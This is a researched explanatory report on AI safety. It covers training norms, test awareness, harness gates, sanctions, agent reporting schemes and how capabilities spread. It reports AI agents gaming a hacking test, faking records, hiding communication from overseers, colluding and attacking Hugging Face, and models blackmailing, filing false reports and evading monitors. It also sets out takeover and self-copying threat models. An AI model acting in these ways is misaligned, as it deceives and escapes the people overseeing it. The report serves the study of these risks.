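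An incident in July 2026 illustrates goal pressure. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets could not be exploited as intended. Most of the agents later involved in misconduct came from a research model that the company described as highly persistent. Those that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of the impossible targets. Many worried that the scoring software would check their transcripts, and some managed to fake parts of the record, although apparently no such check had ever existed. Baum and colleagues note that this combination of a persistent model and impossible tasks illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it operates.

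### From the training signal to the trained model

Baum and colleagues' argument is about which behaviour training makes more likely. They do not claim that any particular model complies only conditionally. Nor do they claim that models have hidden goals, since the goals that training openly rewards are enough for the argument. A training run could still produce an agent that always complies, for instance because a simple habit of never disclosing is easier to learn than a habit with exceptions. However, models can already tell, to some extent, when they are being tested, which makes the exceptions easier to learn.

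The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from the reward to the agent's own choices. A deployed model acts on habits left by training rather than maximising a score, and a habit of refusal might work like a real prohibition. Baum and colleagues allow that something like this could form inside a network, but reply that nothing in the reward favours it over a habit of weighing the penalty against the gain, and that behaviour cannot show which of the two has formed.

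As evidence that penalties can be outweighed, they cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which placed sixteen frontier models in simulated companies. Blackmail or leaking documents was the only way for a model to avoid replacement or reach its goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs. The models wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical before they went ahead, so the norm looks very much like a penalty that their goals outweighed.

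*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the Claude models' behaviour to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model was placed in an unfamiliar drama as an agent, it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, which includes a good deal of science fiction about treacherous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A penalty too small to outweigh the gain from misbehaving would not explain this well, because the gain was the same under every name. A training gap would explain the difference, and developers can try to fill it.

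### Training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on examples of good behavior could make Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less. In three fictional scenarios that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the model misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, some 30 million tokens (word fragments) of text, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such text it fell to about 1%.

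They got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI itself is never tempted and takes no action. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on traps.

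In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns a norm only for situations like those in its training. They weaken Baum and colleagues' argument less than they seem to, because most of this training used example texts, not rewards. Baum and colleagues concede that their point about prices does not apply to such training, but maintain that example texts also contain no information about conduct that nobody noticed. The experiments therefore narrow the conclusion to rewards, which may be unable to teach a norm as anything but a price, while developers have other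 ways to teach.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the order of teaching also matters, because what a model reads first can settle choices that later examples leave open. They trained two models on the same cheese preferences, but first gave one model documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values and the other documents that explained them by affordability. The first model then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible art and fashion. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the team used the method to reduce blackmail and similar acts in two open-weight models, from 54% to 7% and from 68% to 5%, but did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

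Reward training can sometimes carry over to areas it didn't cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which researchers mixed a small amount of training in honesty, fairness and similar traits into a model's normal reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone reduced cheating and deception in other areas.

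Developers have found some training that transfers widely, but they cannot yet tell in advance which training will. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on artificial traps and reached a blackmail rate near zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than its successor Opus 4.5, which had the broader training, in situations far from those traps. They do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. Seven months later Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

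### Models that suspect a test

All of these measurements come from tests, and recent models often judge that they are being tested. When Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real and in 7% of those in which it decided it was in a test. A low rate of misbehaviour may therefore mean that a model has good habits or that it recognised the test. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't always show which. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a method that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test without saying so.

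Suspecting a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that it can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is. The company's researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the results. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones, but they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. Many had guessed its purpose wrongly. Those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions heeded the warning 23% of the time, against 61% for those that guessed correctly.

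This counts against the expectation that models will behave well in tests and badly at work, but it supports the more general point that test scores don't reliably predict conduct elsewhere. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour can never show whether a model complies where nobody would notice, because an experimenter who records a breach has noticed it. They say disguised tests have the same problem, since a pass counts only if the model could not see through the disguise.

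That conclusion seems a little too strong for a closed model. The developer can let the model work normally and later inspect a random sample of its records. Since the developer picks the sample only after the model has acted, the model's conduct in the sample should resemble its conduct in the rest, at least for breaches that a careful auditor can recognise. Inspection would still miss skilfully concealed breaches and anything that happens where the developer keeps no records, which includes every downloaded copy.

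### Making the breach impossible

For norms that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues would remove the model's ability to take the forbidden action rather than rely on its choices. They would do this in the harness, the ordinary software that carries out an agent's decisions. An agent without access to a file cannot read it, however much it would gain. The email agent could write freely to people its owner has approved, but a gate would hold any message to someone else until a human decided whether to send it. The gate works the same way whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching, so engineers can test it and trust the result.

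This is a sensible remedy for an action that depends on a particular tool, permission or network connection. It works less well when the breach lies in the content of a permitted message. The email agent might paraphrase a secret in a note to an approved recipient, and recognising that requires another trained model, which the agent may learn to fool. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor blocked an operation that ten commercial agents needed for ordinary tasks, and nine of them got round it at least once. They propose keeping trained components to a minimum and having the gate refuse whenever it is unsure. They accept that manipulation and misleading framing are too varied for a gate to block, so the model's trained habits still matter there. They also expect companies under competitive pressure to cut corners on gates, because gates slow agents down, so they want such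 protections to be compulsory.

The remedy works only if whoever runs the model wants the gate, which may not be true after a release. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can run the model without the harness and retrain it to make the disclosures its developer penalised, removing both the gate and the trained habits.

Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge may not make it incapable of harm, because the knowledge can remain in the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open-weight models that other researchers had trained to forget material about hacking, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. OpenAI's training in good traits held up better than usual against harmful retraining, but the traits still eroded, only more slowly, and the new owner of a model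 can keep retraining it for as long as they can pay to do so.

A model's trained habits still have some value after its release. Many people who download the model will run it unmodified, perhaps carelessly and without any gate. Its habits may then be the only thing that prevents a breach.

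## Can reporting and sanctions keep AI agents in line?

Human groups rarely rely on conscience alone to enforce a norm. In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, students in groups of four could each pay into a common project. Every unit a student paid in earned the group more than one unit but returned less than one to that student, so each student did best by keeping the money while the others contributed. Without punishment, contributions dwindled. They rose when students could spend one unit of their own money to take three from someone else, because many of them fined people who gave little. Students did this even though the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so nobody could expect to profit later from punishing a free rider.

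The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had run for generations. In those that lasted, the users themselves, or guards who answered to them, watched for cheating. Penalties usually started small and grew with repeated offences. Reputation also did much to deter cheating, since a farmer who stole water had to go on living beside the people he had stolen from.

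AI agents may not care what others think of them, so proposals for governing them rely more heavily on the penalty itself. A penalty deters a self-interested agent if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from the breach. The email agent gains 10 points from a breach and faces a penalty of 50, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of detection. At a 30% chance, the expected penalty is 15 points, which is enough to deter it, but at 15% the expected penalty is only 7.5 points, less than the agent gains from the breach.

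An enforcer who can detect only 15% of breaches could raise the penalty to 67 points instead. But an agent can't lose more than it has. Deterring an agent with only 20 points to lose requires a detection rate above 50%, and an agent with 8 points to lose will gain from the breach even if it is certain to be caught. Agents can also lower the chance of detection by putting effort into hiding.

### The governance graph

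*Institutional AI* proposes governing groups of agents through a public "governance graph". The proposal consists of two papers from January 2026, one on the theory and one on an experiment. The graph is a set of states connected by arrows. In the theoretical paper's most detailed version, an agent starts as Active and can move to Warning, Fined and Suspended. Each state determines what the agent may do. Each arrow has a trigger, such as a suspicious pattern of prices, and a waiting period before it can apply to the same agent again. Some arrows lead back to Active, so an agent can recover its standing through good conduct.

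Two programs run the system. The Oracle searches public records for the detection signals listed in the rules. The Controller imposes the penalty and can make only the transitions that the published rules allow. Unlike a norm taught in training, every rule includes an "or else" clause that specifies the consequence of a breach. The paper proposes relying on formal penalties alone because AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that help to keep people honest.

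A simpler graph with just two states, Active and Suspended, would be easier to check, but it would treat a small anomaly like a major fraud. A bold agent might also accept an occasional suspension in exchange for what it gains by breaking the rules.

The paper's central claim is that compliance becomes an equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others comply. The proof subtracts the sanction from the payoff of any agent that deviates, so no agent gains by deviating if the sanction is larger than the biggest possible gain. The proof is correct, but it assumes perfect detection because it applies the sanction to every deviation. If every deviation is detected, a sanction of 11 is enough to deter an agent that would gain 10, but at a 30% detection rate the sanction would have to exceed 33. The proof also covers only agents that deviate alone. Several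 agents that break a rule together may each gain more than they could alone, and a sanction set for a lone offender would then be too small.

The experimental half of *Institutional AI* adds the chance of detection back to the condition. Two AI agents each ran a simulated firm, and both firms made the same two products. Prices fell as total output rose, so the firms could earn more by dividing the market, one product each. The researchers ran 90 trials under each of three regimes, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. With no rules, 50% of trials ended in severe collusion. A ban in the agents' instructions reduced this only to 44%, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the ban than without it. With the governance graph, 5.6% of trials ended in severe collusion.

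Penalties clearly changed what these agents did, but not by threat alone. The system took action in 81 of the 90 trials, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Enforcement was also easier because every firm's output and market share were public. Two of the four detection signals were the same measures of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so an agent that learned to stay just below the thresholds would have appeared to have stopped colluding. The paper acknowledges that agents might game fixed thresholds in this way.

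### Agents that report their competitors

Few settings are as transparent as that market, and a platform with thousands of agents cannot practically check everything they do, but it could ask them to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments. In the first, agents marketed products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake where the fish stock would collapse if they caught too much. Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent could report another. An agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

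Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some were models that the researchers had trained on poor advice and insecure code, material unrelated to the three environments. Others were ordinary models instructed to win at any cost. These instructions came in three versions, ranging from a general call for aggression to an explicit suggestion to misuse the reporting tool.

Under the simplest scheme, a single report removed the agent it named. Bad agents broke the norms more often than good ones, and they also filed false reports to get rid of competitors. One wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". The models with the unrelated bad training did this even though nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones, but on the lake, those models' reports were mostly accurate.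 A marketing agent gains from removing any competitor, while a fishing agent gains most from removing those that take too many fish.

One fix is to have another model check each report before any agent is removed. This helped in all twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent. But an agent that made a false accusation faced no penalty when its report failed the check, and it could try again in the next round. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. That punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate lies, and some reports failed only because the checking model, which was small and cheap, made an error.

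Their better repair gives each reporter a reliability score. It starts at 2/3, rises with each report that passes the check and falls with each one that fails. The system adds up the scores of everyone who reports a given agent and runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but a reporter whose score has fallen below 2/3 needs others to report the same agent. In the basic version, the score after *v* valid and *f* false reports is (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). A reporter can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its score is still 0.52.

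The final version gives each false report more weight than the last. It replaces *f* in the formula with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the overall weight of false reports. If *k* is 3, an agent with three valid and three false reports has a score of 0.21, and one with ten of each has a score of 0.07. As in Ostrom's villages, the penalty is small for an isolated mistake and grows with repetition.

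The table shows how well each scheme separated violators from compliant agents when the bad agents were the models with unrelated bad training. A score of 1 means the scheme did no better than removing agents at random.

| Scheme | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove reporters whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
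| Weigh reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weigh by reliability, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

When the schemes caught violators at the same rate, the best one wrongly removed about half the share of compliant agents that the simplest one did. The version with escalating penalties came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. But when the researchers explicitly told chatbots to misuse the reporting tool, removing false accusers worked far better, scoring 6.83 against 1.83. The best scheme therefore depends on what kind of offender the platform faces, which its designers may not know.

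The simulations also left out some likely ways of evading enforcement. No agent tried to fool the checking model, and no removed agent came back under a new name. An agent whose score had fallen to 0.07 could raise it to 0.67 by coming back as a newcomer.

### Breaking the rules together

Competitors have a reason to report one another, even if they sometimes lie, but agents that want the same thing have a reason to keep quiet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, while taking the hacking test that contained impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

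OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents had improvised. Over five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The agents' main aim was to pass the test. They hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. The investigators thought the agents cared more about this than about finding legitimate solutions. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because it might help the group and because they tended to help their "peers". One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may partly explain this.

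The agents also had norms of their own. A shared resource could have an "owner", and other agents could call for a hold or a veto before anyone changed it. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, and waited for objections before replacing the file. The owner later thanked it. Other agents were less scrupulous, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose. So these agents could often follow a rule that helped the group, even while they broke the rules of the company running them.

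METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer that quotes three agents that considered doing so. Ye and Steinhardt's good agents, by contrast, were instructed to report violations and were competing with the agents they reported.

The agents' mistaken fear that the scoring software would check their records deterred few of them from cheating. It also led at least a fifth of those in the investigators' sample to show clear interest in tampering with the records. In terms of the deterrence condition, these agents tried to lower the chance of detection instead of giving up the gain.

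OpenAI had an earlier chance to step in. Agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later the company replaced the affected system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had begun to communicate again. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that the company admitted its researchers had not understood the wider significance of what they had found. Deleting the board removed a tool but did not change the models, so the agents learned nothing from it.

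Sanctions require someone to establish what happened, and even afterwards it was difficult to work out who had done what. The records were too long to read by hand, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) draws attention to this dependence. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying, but they were not confident they would have detected it.

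### What can anyone take from an AI?

A prison sentence is a serious loss because a person has only one life. An AI agent is a single run of a model, and its operator can start thousands more from the same weights. Ending one run does not affect the others, and it makes little difference to a run that was about to end anyway.

The July agents exploited this. Some experiments on the scoring system were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter argued that its target had already lost any chance of a good score, while the experiment could save hundreds of others. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments while sending useful information back to the group.

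If agents value the success of other copies, deterring one copy takes a much larger penalty. Suppose a breach gains 10 points for each of 100 copies, and only the copy that commits it risks a penalty. With a 30% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 3,333 points, compared with 33 if the copy valued only its own gain. If the enforcer instead suspended all 100 copies whenever it caught one, a penalty of 50 points per copy would be enough, because the group's expected loss would be 1,500 points against a gain of 1,000. Collective punishment is easier to justify here than it is for a family, where it would be unjust, because copies of a model share the same trained dispositions and one copy's conduct is evidence about the rest. But suspension also cuts off every customer who uses the model properly, which gives its developer a strong reason to be lenient.

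OpenAI did something similar with the research model behind most of the attack. It deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. This certainly prevents that model from doing more harm, but it is much less clear whether it deters other models. A model can respond to such a precedent only if it learns of the precedent and gives weight to whether it will be used in the future.

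Some agents do weigh risks to themselves. One of the July agents had planned an experiment that might have helped the group understand the scoring. It dropped the plan after estimating that the attempt had more than a 10% chance, and perhaps more than 20%, of spoiling its own task, while the benefit would matter in fewer than 5% of cases. Deterrence depends on this kind of calculation, but the agent feared losing a test score, which it had only while the task lasted.

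Defenders of sanctions can reply that most agents today have more to lose than that. A trading agent needs capital and an exchange account, a marketing agent needs a platform that will carry its posts, and a programming agent needs permission to change its employer's software. All of them need someone to pay for their computing. Removing these things stops an agent whether or not it minds. On 13 July Hugging Face revoked the access of the agents still inside its systems. Some found that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, and one told the board that this line of attack was dead.

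The reply is good for agents whose accounts and money come from an identifiable owner. The owner can lose a deposit or a contract and so has a reason to restrain the agent, even if the agent itself is indifferent. Longer-lasting identities would make this more effective, and the experimental paper in *Institutional AI* cites a proposal to give each agent a cryptographic identity that nobody can forge. An agent could use it to prove that it is the same one as yesterday, but not that it has no other identities, so platforms would also have to link each identity to a person or company, or make new ones expensive.

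The reply is weaker where agents can find resources elsewhere. The July agents used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet and worked partly from someone else's rented computer. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) identifies decentralised finance, in which software handles transactions without a bank in the middle, as an area where institutional oversight faces structural limits. An agent that held its own money there could lose its account on every ordinary platform and still pay for computing. If it also had a copy of its own weights, no operator could suspend it.

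### When nobody is left to punish

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the companies involved could still cut them off. A system that disabled everyone able to stop it would face no penalty, so the threat of punishment can deter such an attempt only if it might fail.

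Suppose success is worth 1,000 points to the system, and a failed attempt always brings a penalty of 50. The attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above about 4.8%. Raising the penalty to 500 moves the threshold to one in three, if the system has that much to lose. Deterrence therefore weakens as the system becomes more capable, even if the enforcer catches every failure. A patient system could also wait until its chances were good, so a long period without attempts would not show that the threat was working.

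Nuclear states face a similar problem with a surprise attack, so they keep submarines at sea that can retaliate even after everything on land is lost. It is hard to think of a comparable force that could survive an AI takeover and still deprive the AI of something it valued.

Sanctions could still apply to the smaller breaches that a takeover would probably require first, such as collecting other people's credentials or opening a hidden channel to other agents. Enforcers can punish these breaches while they still have control, and repeated ones would give them a reason to withdraw the model. After the break-in, OpenAI announced more preventive changes. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* lists tighter limits on internet access, more isolated test environments, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and a pause in some activity whenever staff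 cannot quickly explain a security alert. The first two make a breach harder and the others help people notice it in time, so all four can work even on an agent that has nothing to lose.

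## How do AI capabilities spread beyond their developer, and how fast?

OpenAI could lock away the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because it still held the weights. A capability can leave its developer's control in five ways. The developer can publish the weights, or a thief can steal them. A competitor can train its own model on the original model's answers, or build an equally good one through its own research. The original model might also copy itself to other computers. A competitor training its own model is a form of proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, even though the original model isn't released.

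### Published and stolen weights

Whoever holds a model's weights can publish them, and many companies do. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI as a risk to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems. American companies publish models too, and none of these developers can recall the copies.

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. The files of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware, running the model takes at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and more to serve many users. Few individuals own such hardware, but companies, governments and well-funded criminals can buy or rent it. But smaller models that run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within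 a year, according to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI.

To steal a model, a thief needs access to the developer's servers, or help from an employee who has it, and enough time to copy the files out. Files the size of Kimi K3's would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. A developer can make the copying slower and easier to notice by tightly limiting outgoing traffic. No such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but that is only weak reassurance, because a thief who wants to use a model in secret won't announce the theft and the victim may not notice it. The police could seize a stolen copy but would struggle to prove that it was the only one.

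### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with an account on the stronger model's service and some computers of its own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could look like heavy use by an ordinary customer. MiniMax allegedly conducted more than 13 million of the exchanges. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that MiniMax also allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within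 24 hours of its release.

In September 2026 Anthropic made further accusations, attributing over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own and kept Claude's reasoning as training material.

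Anthropic can close such accounts, but it can't take back the answers or make another company's model unlearn them. The effect of this distillation is unclear. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, although US agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese firms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the agencies' measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

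### Independent training at falling cost

Rivals also catch up through their own research. For about a year, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

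Companies with less money can reach a given level of capability later, because doing so gets cheaper over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs only a sixth of the computing to match last year's model. If the first training run cost $100 million, matching it *t* years later costs $100 million divided by 6^*t*. The table also gives the result for a threefold yearly improvement, to show how much the cost depends on the rate.

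| Time after the first run | Cost at sixfold a year | Cost at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $55 million | $69 million |
| 1 year | $17 million | $33 million |
| 2 years | $2.8 million | $11 million |
| 3 years | $0.5 million | $3.7 million |

At the sixfold rate, the cost drops below $100,000 after just under four years, which a small group could afford. This assumes that the rate holds, that followers learn about each improvement as soon as the leaders do, and that the price of computing stays the same. The cost would fall faster if chips got cheaper, and more slowly if developers kept their improvements secret. The figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, so a newcomer would pay more than the table shows.

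The computing needed to reach a similar capability fell much faster than this in one case. In data from Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training computing. At the sixfold rate, it would have needed a bit under half. Moonshot may have been unusually efficient or had help from distillation. The estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, may also be too high.

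If another developer trains a similarly capable model independently, there is no stolen copy for a government to recover. The government can only restrict future training runs, for example by controlling the supply of chips.

### A system that copies itself

To copy itself beyond its developer's control, an AI system would have to read its own weights, send them past the developer's defences and find computers able to run them. The evidence so far comes from laboratory tests. In one, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reached other people's computers, but OpenAI could still stop them by deactivating their model.

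An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy itself much more easily than one that runs on a closed model, since it can download its own weights from a public website. It would still need suitable hardware and a way to pay for it, so cloud companies could cut off any copies they recognised. Reversing an escape would mean finding every copy before it could make more.

### Measuring the lag

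The lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Analysts measure it by counting back from the day an open model's weights became public to the day a closed model first reached the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the lag on this scale has gone up and down without a clear trend.

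The method slightly understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose the best closed score rises from 150 to 154 in November, and an open model scores 151 the following April. The analyst would record a lag of five months, counted from November, even though the open model scored only one point higher than the previous best closed model.

For hacking, the most detailed public measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released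 in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

In a longer test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

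The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, although that model usually made less progress.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected company. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep up a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly. Most importantly, the open models matched closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking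 ability AISI had seen. The measured lag was therefore not a prediction of how soon open models would match those two.

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 later that month. In the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

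Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In a test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI uses item response theory to combine results from several benchmarks. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so CAISI can compare models that took different tests, but an estimate based on few tests is imprecise. CAISI based its hacking score for Kimi K3 only on the Chrome flaws. It had more test results for GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 and its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

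In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's own hacking index to estimate how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged. US government testers put the same model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
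|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 2 months |
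| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | about 6 months |

Much of the variation in the estimated lag comes from the choice of tests. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general scale, yet far behind at writing exploits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to popular benchmarks and somewhat weakened its wider ability. In *Import AI 465*, he also sees a sign of this kind of weakness in GLM-5.2's larger lag on the simulated network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may be responsible for the gap. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for exploits, since a model trained on their answers would then see few examples.

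The average lag of four months that Epoch AI found corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures differ because the best closed models advance in jumps rather than at a steady rate.

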